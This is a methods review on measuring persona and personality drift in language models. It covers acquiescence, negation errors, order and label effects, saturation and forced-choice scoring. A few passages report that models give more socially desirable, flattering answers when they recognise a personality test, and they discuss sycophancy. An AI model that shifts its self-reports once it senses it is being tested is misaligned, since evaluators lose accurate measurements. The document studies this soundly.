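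The result held when Meyer and colleagues let the models see their earlier answers, took the answers from the models' probabilities instead of their text, or reversed the order of the options. The correlation ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across the ten combinations they tried.

Published alphas for models therefore mean little unless the questionnaire is balanced. The study did not include a value questionnaire, but high consistency is least informative for questionnaires with no reverse-keyed items, such as the PVQ. The choice of items can also change a model's profile. If a model has a response bias of 0.5 on a five-point scale, its trait score is one point higher on the forward-keyed items than on the recoded reverse-keyed ones.

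Models may still have dispositions despite these results. *Machine individuality* (2026) looks for them in how models rate words on 14 properties, including morality and emotional tone. It separates the judgments that models share, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own reactions to individual words. These individual reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on the property. A model with a strong response bias can still differ from other models in how it responds to content.

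### The direction of the bias

Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards high ratings and others towards low ones. If models had picked up the human habit of agreeing, nearly all of them should favour high ratings. They argue that the finding also makes sycophancy, a trained tendency to tell users what they want to hear, an unlikely explanation. If sycophancy took the form of agreeing with everything, the bias should be positive, and if it took the form of desirable answers, it should show up in the trait estimates. Each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size within an inventory, but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks.

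Braun concluded instead that models lean towards "no" in English. When a neutral question with two options became a yes/no question, the five models gave the answer corresponding to the second option, "no", between 31% and 203% more often. But Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option for 2,915 of the 3,394 neutral questions. If it did so partly because that option came first, its increase in "no" answers would be partly an order effect.

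Adding up the "no" answers to the "agree" and "disagree" phrasings avoids this baseline, and in English it showed four of the five models leaning towards "yes". In the same test on Braun's German questions, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small lean towards "no", Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o is one answer out of 755 away from perfect balance. On the Polish questions, all five lean towards "yes". So these data don't support a general preference for "no", and the same model can lean in different directions in different languages.

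An older study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), also found differences between models. It reworded 176 two-option survey questions to suggest one of the answers. For example, one question asked whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the coronavirus outbreak, and the new version began "Wouldn't you agree" and suggested "more united". The change in how often models chose the suggested answer ranged from −11.9 percentage points in Llama 2 13B to +18.5 in Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B. Six of the nine models moved significantly towards the suggested answer, as people do.

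On this one bias, most of the models responded fairly similarly to people. Tjuatja and colleagues still concluded that models don't behave like human respondents, partly because the models' answers also shifted in response to changes that people ignore. Suggestive wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 5.5 points, while scrambling letters inside the words moved them by up to 28.7 points in the other direction. Braun objects to the suggestive wording because it's unclear whether "no" to "wouldn't you agree" expresses disagreement.

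A lean towards "yes" may also be hard to distinguish from an opinion. Questions with known correct answers avoid this problem. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They subtracted each model's accuracy on questions where "no" was correct from its accuracy where "yes" was correct. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" (+0.10), while Claude Opus 4.7, from the same developer, leaned towards "no" (−0.25). The researchers switched off written reasoning wherever they could, so the results apply mainly to immediate answers.

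A lean towards "yes" may reflect different things in different models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "yes" combines a verdict, a particular word and, often, a place in the list of options. In 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, the mix of these varied by model, so researchers can't use a model's yes/no answers to correct its ratings on a five-point scale.

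### Misread negation

A model may also agree with a statement and its reversal because it misreads one of them. If it overlooks the "not" in "I do not enjoy meeting people", it will answer as if the item were "I enjoy meeting people", even if it has no bias toward high ratings.

Models have serious trouble with negation. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy was lower on the versions with "not", falling from 52.3% to 33.6% on average and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of this may be due to ambiguity, because "Is it not correct that...?" can also be a rhetorical way of asking for agreement. The lean towards one answer didn't depend on negation, since most of the models that leaned heavily overall also leaned towards one answer on the questions without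 negation.

An October 2026 audit of decision models, which return a probability for each point on a rating scale and write no text, adds support for the rival explanation. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 14 of these models and 47 ordinary text-generating models the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questionnaire items as each employee would. Thirteen items, all about organisational change, were reverse-keyed. The first three columns of numbers show how far the models' raw ratings were above or below those of the people in the survey, in human standard deviations of an acquiescence index. The last column shows the forward-keyed mean minus the raw reverse-keyed mean, a difference that was 2.00 in people.

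| | Forward-keyed | Reverse-keyed | Both combined | Gap between the two means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median text-generating model | −1.20 | +1.40 | +0.21 | 1.20 |
| Decider v1.1 27B | +0.20 | +1.98 | +1.09 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6 Luna (decision version) | +0.78 | +2.18 | +1.48 | 1.45 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | −0.85 | +6.20 | +2.68 | 0.21 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.41 | +3.68 | +3.54 | 1.05 |

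Solar Decide Flash agreed too much with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as expected from a response bias. Decider's ratings of forward-keyed items were close to human ratings, and nearly all of its excess agreement came from reverse-keyed items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found this pattern in five of the 14 decision models and a weaker form of it in two more. They think mistakes on reversed and negated items explain it better than a general tendency to agree. The median text-generating model's ratings were closer to the midpoint than people's on both kinds of item. They were too low on one kind and too high on the other, so the errors largely cancelled out and the model showed little acquiescence overall.

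Microsoft-Decision-1 is the extreme case, with an average rating of 3.86 for "I usually resist new ideas", compared with the employees' 1.86. At least in English, this item has no "not" to overlook, so the model may have rated how much the employee cares about new ideas in general, regardless of whether the statement was for or against them.

With a single trait, the two explanations can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a respondent has a true score of 4 on a five-point scale and misreads half of the reverse-keyed items. The forward-keyed mean is 4, and the raw reverse-keyed mean is 3 instead of 2. A respondent with a true score of 3.5 and a response bias of 0.5 gives the same means. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's interpretation therefore relies on the simulated employees having roughly the same attitudes as the real ones.

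A second trait helps if its score is on the other side of the midpoint. If a proportion q of the reverse-keyed items is misread, the formulas from the measurement equation give:

estimated trait = m + (1 − q)(θ − m)

estimated bias = q(θ − m)

If a model with a calm and agreeable persona (agreeableness 4, neuroticism 2) misreads half of the reversed items, its estimated bias is +0.5 for agreeableness and −0.5 for neuroticism. A real preference for high ratings would produce a positive bias for both traits. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias keeps its direction within an inventory, which fits a real response bias better than misreading.

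They also repeated their IPIP-NEO analysis after dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation. The correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed ratings changed by −0.03 to +0.08, so misread negation cannot account for much of that result. In a fresh chat, nothing marks an item such as "tends to find fault with others" as reversed.

Random misreading also cannot explain all of the answers that Braun collected. Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to 1,289 of the English "agree" questions and "no" to 2,105. It should therefore have said "yes" to about 2,105 of the "disagree" questions if it never misread "disagree" as "agree", and to about 1,289 if it always did. Occasional misreading would give a number in between, but the model said "yes" to 3,125.

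A more direct test would reverse each statement in two ways, by inserting a negating word such as "not" and by rephrasing it without one. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) uses both kinds. If a model agrees too often with only the first kind, it is probably misreading negation.

### From differences between models to drift

None of these experiments followed a model through a conversation. Meyer and colleagues treated each model as one respondent in its default state, with the randomness in its answers turned off. They found that biases differ widely between models. But a constant bias cancels out when researchers measure change, so to study drift they need to know whether a single model's bias changes during a conversation, for example between turn 5 and turn 40.

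There are some reasons to suspect that the bias changes. It was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks than within either, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. In the Lithuanian audit, GPT-6 Luna had an acquiescence shift of 0.53 standard deviations when it wrote its answers and 1.48 when used as a decision model. However, the prompts also differed, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė couldn't confirm that both services ran the same model. If the format of a request can change the bias, forty turns of conversation might change it too, but none of these studies measured that.

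Meyer and colleagues came closest to testing a long context when they left the earlier items visible. The relationship between reversed items and consistency remained, but this is again a comparison across models. Comparing each model's bias with and without the earlier items would be more relevant to drift.

Misreading could also produce false drift. If a model overlooked more reversals as the conversation got longer, its estimated traits would all move towards the midpoint. A persona that started with an agreeableness of 4 and a neuroticism of 2 would seem to become less kind and less calm. A researcher could easily mistake this for the loss of an assigned persona, although the bias estimates for the two traits would move in opposite directions, which would be a warning sign.

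The results of Serapio-García and colleagues are more encouraging for drift research, because their variation comes from giving the same model different prompts. They also told models to have a trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "talkative" with qualifiers such as "extremely". The average rank correlation between the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score was at least 0.80 in 11 of the 12 models tested. A balanced questionnaire can therefore detect a large change in persona. But these prompts described the trait in words close to those of the items, so this task was much easier than detecting a gradual change that no one has described to the model.

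The 81–90% figure is the share of differences between models that bias explains, so it can't be used to estimate how much of one model's drift comes from bias. If agreeableness falls by half a point by turn 40, a researcher can't assume that bias caused 0.4 points of the drop. It might explain all of the drop or none of it. To find out, the researcher needs forward-keyed and reverse-keyed ratings from the same model at both the baseline turn and turn 40.

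## Experiments that reorder questions and answer options

Reverse-keyed items can reveal a general habit of agreeing, but ratings also depend on the questionnaire's layout and wording. Researchers test this by shuffling the items, reordering or relabelling the answer options, or paraphrasing the statements. If any of these changes happened between the baseline turn and turn 40, its effect on the ratings could be mistaken for drift.

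Item order matters because a respondent answers each question with the earlier ones in mind. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people who were asked about Bill Clinton first called him honest and trustworthy, compared with 57% of those who had just rated Al Gore. A pollster who asked about Clinton first in one survey and after Gore in the next could report a seven-point rise even though nobody had changed their mind. The same can happen with a model that sees its earlier items and answers. If the researcher puts each item in a separate copy of the transcript, item order can't affect the answers.

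The order of the answer options can affect a model's answers. A model that tends to pick the first option will agree more often if the list starts with "strongly agree". Researchers may also reword items between turns so that the model can't simply copy its earlier answer. But even if its persona hasn't changed, the model might rate "is sometimes rude to others" at turn 5 differently from "can be dismissive or impolite" at turn 40.

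Using exactly the same questionnaire at every turn prevents the simplest form of all three problems. But it doesn't show whether the result would hold with another layout, and it doesn't help if the model becomes more likely to choose the first option as the conversation goes on.

### Shuffled items

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than two million responses for their PERSIST project. They used the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism and psychopathy. Each model received the items one at a time, with its earlier answers in context, in 250 random orders. The temperature was 0, so nearly all the variation should come from the order. The abstract gives 25 models, all with public weights, but the methods section lists 29, including two proprietary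 Claude models. Six of the 29 were used only in the reasoning experiments, leaving 23 for most comparisons.

Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings across the 250 orders. Larger models varied less, but even Llama 3.1 405B, the only model in the size comparison with more than 400 billion parameters, had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. They also warn that larger models gave more extreme trait scores, so some of their apparent stability may come from ratings near the ends of the scale having less room to vary.

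An item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if, for example, the model rates it 5 in 90% of orders and 4 in the rest. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the item ratings rise and fall together. Suppose each of the nine agreeableness items has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the researcher uses a different random order at each turn. The difference between two agreeableness scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the items vary independently, and about 0.42 if each order shifts all nine ratings by the same amount. A half-point drop would be strong evidence of a change in the first case, but reordering alone could plausibly produce it in the second.

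The amount of noise also depends on the persona. Models playing a teacher or a Buddhist monk varied less than the default assistant, while models with a profile based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia varied more. A noise estimate from the start of a conversation may therefore be wrong by turn 40 if the persona has changed.

A more recent study, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found much less variation. Four models played 75 fictional characters and public figures, each described in five ways. For each description, the models answered 18 items from a newer Big Five inventory, the BFI-2, five times in different random orders. The items measure six narrow traits, or facets, with three items each. Of the 9,000 facet scores, 61% were identical all five times, and 78% varied by at most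 a third of a point, which is the effect of one item moving by one point. The average difference between a facet's highest and lowest score was 0.22.

The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree. Zhang and colleagues used newer models, a shorter questionnaire and five orders instead of 250, and one of their five descriptions stated the character's traits outright. They also report averages of three items, which vary less than single items. But the largest difference between two administrations was still 2.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If a researcher got such an outlier at turn 40, it would look like a complete change of character. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by using the median of the five scores.

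In PERSIST, ratings varied more when models reasoned before answering, and those from OpenAI's gpt-oss models varied more with each increase in reasoning effort. These experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so a model's reasoning could differ between runs and lead to a different rating. Reasoning also made most of the gpt-oss and Qwen3 models put more probability on the rating they gave. An expected rating calculated from the probabilities after a single chain of reasoning can therefore look very precise and still change on the next run. With reasoning models, researchers need to average over several complete runs.

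### Earlier answers left in view

PERSIST also compared models that could see their earlier questionnaire answers with models that received each item in a new chat. This experiment used paraphrased items, because shuffling has no effect when the model sees only one item at a time. Seeing earlier answers made the ratings of the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much more variable, and those of the four larger models less variable. With only four large models, it is unclear how general the second result is. The reported p-value (p < 0.001) doesn't show whether it holds for other large models. The test can't give a p-value below 0.125 for four observations, so it must have counted individual questions rather than models.

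The larger models may have been matching new answers to old ones, which would hide drift. In smaller models, leaving the questionnaire in the transcript may instead add noise. Asking the items in a copy of the conversation is safer in both cases.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that models used in therapy or teaching may shift their stance within a session. Their data don't show this directly, because the conversation they tested contained only questionnaire items.

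### Preferences for positions and labels

Early language models could complete a personality test without responding to the content of its items. In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave about 1,000 Big Five items to models that had not been trained as assistants. GPT-NeoX-20B chose the first option, "very accurate", for 98.9% of them. Its openness score was still 3.38, close to the human average of 3.44, because the inventory mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, the score fell to 2.62, as far below the midpoint as it had been above it.

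Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of preference in 43 models, using 25 questions from a US census survey. They presented the options in every possible order, up to a limit for long lists, and defined a model's A-bias on a question with k options as:

A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

If only content mattered, the A-bias would be 0, because each answer appears under "A" equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. It persisted when the researchers also moved the letter "A" to random positions in the list, so the models were partly responding to the letter itself. After averaging over all the orders, the answers of models without instruction tuning were close to uniformly random. Instruction-tuned models' answers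 varied more from question to question, but even for GPT-4, the answers to only 6 of the 25 questions were closer to the census results than to random choice.

The direction of order bias differs among newer models, and its size varies widely. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually in favour of later options. That would be 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than most changes researchers might look for in a drift study. By contrast, *Stance Drift* (2026) reports almost the same overall result with the options running from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" (0.570) and in reverse (0.584), although opposite shifts on individual questions could have cancelled out.

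A model's preference for the first or last answer can change direction between question formats. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested order effects in follow-up questions within a conversation and found that most were small. But gpt-5-mini favoured the first-listed answer by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view openly, and the last-listed answer by 23.3 points in yes/no questions. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from every later score.

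*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model choose between pairs of statements and found that swapping their order changed about 9% of its choices. Repeating identical requests changed only 1.4%, so most of the 9% was due to order. In one set of questions the model chose the second statement more often, and in another it showed almost no overall preference for either position. The final scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982.

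Such a high correlation is reassuring for comparing statements or models, but less so for drift research, because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that changes all the scores equally. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when varying the role, topic, language and temperature in a test of cultural values. The ranking of the models held up, but their absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A drift study depends on the absolute scores because it compares a model with itself.

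### What averaging over both directions repairs

The usual remedy is to ask each question twice, once with the scale in each direction, then convert the answers to a common scale and average them. Suppose a persona's agreeableness is 4.0, and a preference for later options adds 0.4 when "strongly agree" comes last and subtracts 0.4 when it comes first. The two scores are 4.4 and 3.6, which average to 4.0. If the preference doubles by turn 40, the scores become 4.8 and 3.2, and the average is still 4.0. A researcher who only used the scale with "strongly agree" last would report a rise of 0.4.

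Researchers can reverse a scale in more than one way, and each way removes different preferences. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers in place and reverses their labels, so that 1 means what the highest number meant before. The table shows the effect of averaging answers from each kind of reversed scale with answers from an ordinary list that runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

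| Second version of the scale | Preference for a position in the list | Preference for a number | Preference for the word "agree" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers stay in place, labels reversed | Cancels | Cancels | Remains |
| Whole list printed from 5 to 1 | Cancels | Remains | Remains |
| List printed from 5 to 1, labels reversed | Remains | Cancels | Remains |

Reordering questions or answer options does not remove acquiescence. Removing it still requires reverse-keyed items. The reversed scales that Meyer and colleagues suggest for questionnaires without such items have the same limitation.

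Averaging also fails near the ends of the scale. If the persona's agreeableness is 4.8, a preference of 0.4 gives scores of 5.0 and 4.4, because the first can't go above 5. When the preference doubles, the scores are 5.0 and 4.0, and the average falls from 4.7 to 4.5 even though the persona hasn't changed.

A more serious problem is that an average of 3 may come from a model that always chose 3 or from one that always picked the first option. Researchers can only tell these cases apart by comparing the scores from the two directions. GPT-NeoX-20B's two openness scores, for example, average 3.00.

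When a model's probabilities are available, researchers can also measure its preferences among the answer options directly. Song and colleagues did this by replacing the statement with meaningless content. Hasan and colleagues describe an older correction that uses the same idea and divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives it for an empty question. In a drift study, researchers could repeat the empty item at turn 40 to check whether the preference itself had changed.

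Reversing the scale for every item doubles the number of queries. On a fixed budget, using both directions is usually better than repeating one, because repetition averages out random variation but leaves the layout's own bias in place. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison using GPT-4 in which spreading samples over different option orders gave 62.5% agreement, against 60.9% for repeated samples at the same cost.

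### Paraphrased items and fine-tuning

For the paraphrasing experiment in PERSIST, another model wrote 100 versions of each question, and two of the researchers checked them. In the four largest models, the ratings varied more across paraphrases than across item orders. The smaller models showed no significant difference. Two versions of an item are rarely exactly equal in strength, so the large models' variation across paraphrases isn't necessarily a weakness. A model that responds to small differences in meaning might rate "is prone to start arguments" differently from "starts quarrels with others".

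Most changes from rephrasing seem to be small. *The Generation Gap* (2024) tested eight versions of the prompt on 249 questions from the World Values Survey. At least one answer was inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of them, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. The study used the average over the eight prompts as the model's score. Averaging also works for measuring drift, as long as every turn uses the same prompts. The researcher can then also calculate the change for each wording separately. A change that appears with only one wording probably reflects the wording more than the persona.

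Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of texts, might make a model less sensitive to wording. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They then asked the models to answer the IPIP-NEO as 32 personality types, one for each combination of high and low on the five traits. The models answered with numbers, words or letters. Rajput and colleagues report that the variance of the answers fell by about 15–33% and conclude that fine-tuning makes questionnaires more reliable.

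However, they calculated this variance across the 32 personality types. A model that plays 32 different characters well should give widely varying answers, so a lower variance may mean that the fine-tuned models distinguished less between the characters. This interpretation fits their other main result, that the fine-tuned models reproduced at most 3 of the 32 full profiles, when chance alone would give 1. To show that fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to rephrasing, they would have to compare the same character's scores across the three formats and check that different characters still got different scores. The models were also small or old, and the largest was GPT-3.5.

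### First-token probabilities and written answers

Researchers can read a model's answer from its first-token probabilities or from the text it writes, and the two may disagree. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them on 414 opinion questions. The option with the most probable letter differed from the written choice in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Much of the mismatch came from refusals, which start with words instead of a letter. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the 70B model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

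On questions with correct answers, a model's written answer was usually better than the answer indicated by its first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B scored 43.1% on a large multiple-choice exam when judged by its written answers and 34.9% when judged by its first tokens. In five of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested, the written answers were also more consistent when the options were shuffled.

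These models are old, and newer ones may follow the requested format closely enough to avoid the problem. Kang found that Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model from 2025, gave almost all of its probability to the two permitted labels. Its sampled answers also matched the probabilities in spot checks. But a model that starts its answer with a bare digit at turn 5 might start with "Well" after forty turns as a talkative character, so researchers should record at every turn how much of the total probability goes to the permitted answers.

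Written answers have a similar weakness, because some contain no valid option. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) describes a scoring method that counts such an answer as an equal fraction of every option, which pulls the average towards the midpoint. If a model always answers 5 on a five-point scale at first, but gives no usable answer in a fifth of its runs at turn 40, its score falls from 5.0 to 4.6 even if its other answers are still 5. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, instead filter out unusable answers. This avoids the pull towards the midpoint, but if a model refuses only certain items, the score at turn 40 covers different items from the score at turn 5. In their tests, asking for the answer in a fixed data format reduced the share of answers without a recognisable option from 1.99% to 1.17%.

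### Saturated items

A rating that never changes may be as hard to interpret as one that changes too easily. Kang gave Qwen3-4B 18 pairs of two-option questions, most of them based on old opinion polls. The model answered both questions in each pair, in both orders. Kang called a pair saturated if the model gave one of the two answers a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. When the model answered directly, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang also tested eight of the pairs with an instruction to answer as a survey respondent in a particular year, and seven were saturated.

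Saturation hides changes in a model's preferences because the probability p of an answer barely moves once it is close to 0 or 1. With two options, the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), can keep changing even then. The table shows the effect of a conversation that lowers the log-odds of "agree" by 2.

| | Probability of "agree" before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undecided item | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.43 |
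| Saturated item | 0.999 | 0.993 | −0.006 |

The underlying shift is the same in both rows, but even a hundred sampled answers to the saturated item would probably include at most one or two disagreements. The expected rating is hardly more helpful. Researchers can track the log-odds instead if the probabilities are available, although it isn't clear that equal shifts in log-odds mean equal changes in persona.

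Saturated answers can also flip completely. In one of Kang's pairs, the probability of "yes" to one question rose by 0.99 when it came second instead of first, compared with seven or eight points in the Clinton and Gore poll. Swapping the labels A and B changed some answers just as sharply. The answer to a saturated item may therefore stay the same throughout a long conversation and then jump to the other end of the scale because of a small change in layout. Kang tested only one small model and no personality items, so the proportion of saturated items could be very different in a Likert questionnaire.

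Saturation could also partly explain why 61% of facet scores were identical in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The scores differed between characters and correlated with the ratings of an online fan community at 0.62 on average, so the items were sensitive to large differences in persona. They may still miss a small shift within one character. Researchers can test this before a drift study by slightly changing the persona instruction, for example from "very kind" to "fairly kind". If an item's rating stays the same in this test, an unchanged rating at turn 40 is only weak evidence that the persona hasn't drifted by a similar amount.

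## Comparisons of ratings with forced choice

Reversing statements and shuffling options can't prevent socially desirable responding. A model that tends to give flattering answers can rate itself 7 out of 7 on every admirable statement, including both "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". In a forced-choice item, the model has to choose which of the two describes it better. If they are equally admirable, neither choice is more flattering, so the model's persona has more influence on the answer. But the answer no longer shows how well each statement describes the model.

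### Models that recognise a personality test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3. They presented the items in batches of 1 to 20 and started a new chat for each batch. GPT-4's scores were more socially desirable when it saw more items at once.

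| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

The average change was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Increasing the number of items from one to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.67 points, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.41 and Llama 2's by 0.12.

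Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey also shifted its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items at once. Another possibility is that batches made GPT-4 less inclined to answer near the midpoint of 3, where most of its single-item scores lay, although exaggerating existing leanings would not have moved extraversion, which started at exactly 3.00.

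Acquiescence can't explain most of the shift either. GPT-4's scores moved by an average of 0.76 points on a version with only forward-keyed items and 0.37 points on a version with only reverse-keyed items. Pure acquiescence would have made the desirable traits rise on one version and fall on the other. An increase in acquiescence could explain why the two figures differ, but so could GPT-4 misreading the negations in the reversed items.

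If a researcher studying drift asked one item at turn 5 and 20 items together at turn 40, the scores could improve this much without any change in the persona. Keeping the batch size constant doesn't fully solve this problem if earlier probes stay in the transcript, because the model may recognise the test more easily the second time.

### Thirty matched pairs

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether forced choice reduces such responding. They first asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate from 1 to 9 how desirable it would be for each statement in a 100-statement Big Five inventory to be true of an adult. Each model rated every statement 30 times, and the two models' averages correlated at 0.993. On a separate list of 100 trait adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Okada and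 colleagues then dropped two statements about voting from the inventory, leaving 98.

From these, an optimisation program selected 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and every combination of two traits had to appear three times. Within these limits, the program made the largest difference in desirability as small as possible. The result was a maximum difference of 0.18 points and an average of 0.03. These are three of the pairs:

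| First statement | Desirability | Second statement | Desirability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (neuroticism, reverse-keyed) | 9.00 |
| Make plans and stick to them (conscientiousness) | 8.75 | Cheer people up (extraversion) | 8.68 |
| Get back at others (agreeableness, reverse-keyed) | 1.03 | Shirk my duties (conscientiousness, reverse-keyed) | 1.03 |

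Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 50 invented personas. Every persona had a known Big Five profile, drawn at random from a realistic distribution, and the prompt described this profile with adjectives and qualifiers such as "very" or "a bit". The models rated all 60 statements on a seven-point scale. They also compared the statements in each pair on a seven-point scale, where the ends meant that the left or right statement was much more accurate and the middle meant "about the same". They did both tasks under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression.

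With ratings, the instruction to make a good impression caused large shifts in the desirable direction on all five traits in all nine models. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models still gave noticeably more desirable answers.

The forced-choice pairs recovered the assigned profiles less accurately than the Likert ratings did. Under the honest instruction, the estimated traits usually correlated more strongly with the assigned ones when the models gave ratings, although most correlations for pairs were still at least 0.5. The pairs were at a disadvantage because the forced-choice form collected only 30 answers, while the Likert form collected 60.

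Pairs produce half as many answers as ratings, which may also make the shifts look smaller. Okada and colleagues divide the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. Fewer answers make the scores noisier, which can increase this standard deviation and make the same average shift look smaller. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average profiles under the two instructions were also much closer together with pairs than with ratings.

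### A trait that falls because another rises

The simplest way to score forced-choice pairs is to count how often the respondent picks a statement for each trait. These counts add up to the same total for everyone, so the scores are ipsative, as *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale* points out.

Suppose a questionnaire compares three traits, with two pairs of statements for each combination of two traits, and the model always picks the statement for its stronger trait. The levels in this table are the persona's true trait levels on a five-point scale.

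| Trait | Before: level | Before: pairs won | Turn 40: level | Turn 40: pairs won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 4.2 | 4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.0 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 6 |

Agreeableness loses half its points although its level hasn't changed, because conscientiousness has overtaken it. If all three levels had risen by half a point, none of the scores would have changed, and the same is true of centred value scores.

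Ipsative scoring also creates negative correlations between traits. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) gives the average correlation between k scales with equal variances as −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for the Big Five. The same applies to changes during a conversation, so if personas that became more conscientious usually became less agreeable, some or all of that relationship may come from the scoring.

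### Separate trait levels from comparisons

Thurstonian item response theory tries to recover separate levels by modelling how the respondent makes each choice. It builds on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed in the 1920s that each option has a psychological value, or utility, and that people choose the option with the higher one. For a personality statement, the utility is how well the statement seems to describe the respondent. For statement 1, which measures agreeableness (θA), and statement 2, which measures conscientiousness (θC), the utilities are:

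u1 = μ1 + λ1·θA + ε1

u2 = μ2 + λ2·θC + ε2

Here μ is the statement's average utility across respondents, ε is noise, and the loading λ is how strongly the utility depends on the trait. The loading is negative for reverse-keyed statements. The choice depends on the difference:

u1 − u2 = (μ1 − μ2) + λ1·θA − λ2·θC + (ε1 − ε2)

The respondent picks statement 1 if this difference is above zero. For graded answers, Okada and colleagues add six thresholds per pair, which divide the range of possible differences into seven intervals, one for each answer.

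To see how this can separate two traits, suppose there is no noise, the μ are equal and every loading is 1 or −1. If both statements are forward-keyed, the difference in utility is θA − θC. If the conscientiousness statement is reverse-keyed, the difference is θA + θC. If a respondent's two differences are 0.5 and 1.5, their agreeableness must be 1.0 and their conscientiousness 0.5. In practice, each answer indicates the difference only roughly, so the method needs many pairs.

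It also needs many respondents, because the researcher must estimate μ and λ from the data. Okada and colleagues fitted one scoring model to up to 900 questionnaires, pooled across nine language models, 50 personas and two instructions. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 people in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* and found that reliability fell in some conditions when the sample had only 100 people.

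A single conversation gives only one questionnaire per probed turn. The researcher could estimate the scoring model's parameters beforehand from hundreds of personas and keep them fixed, but this assumes that each statement still relates to its trait in the same way at turn 40. The model also treats traits as normally distributed around zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero when there are few answers and makes real changes look smaller.

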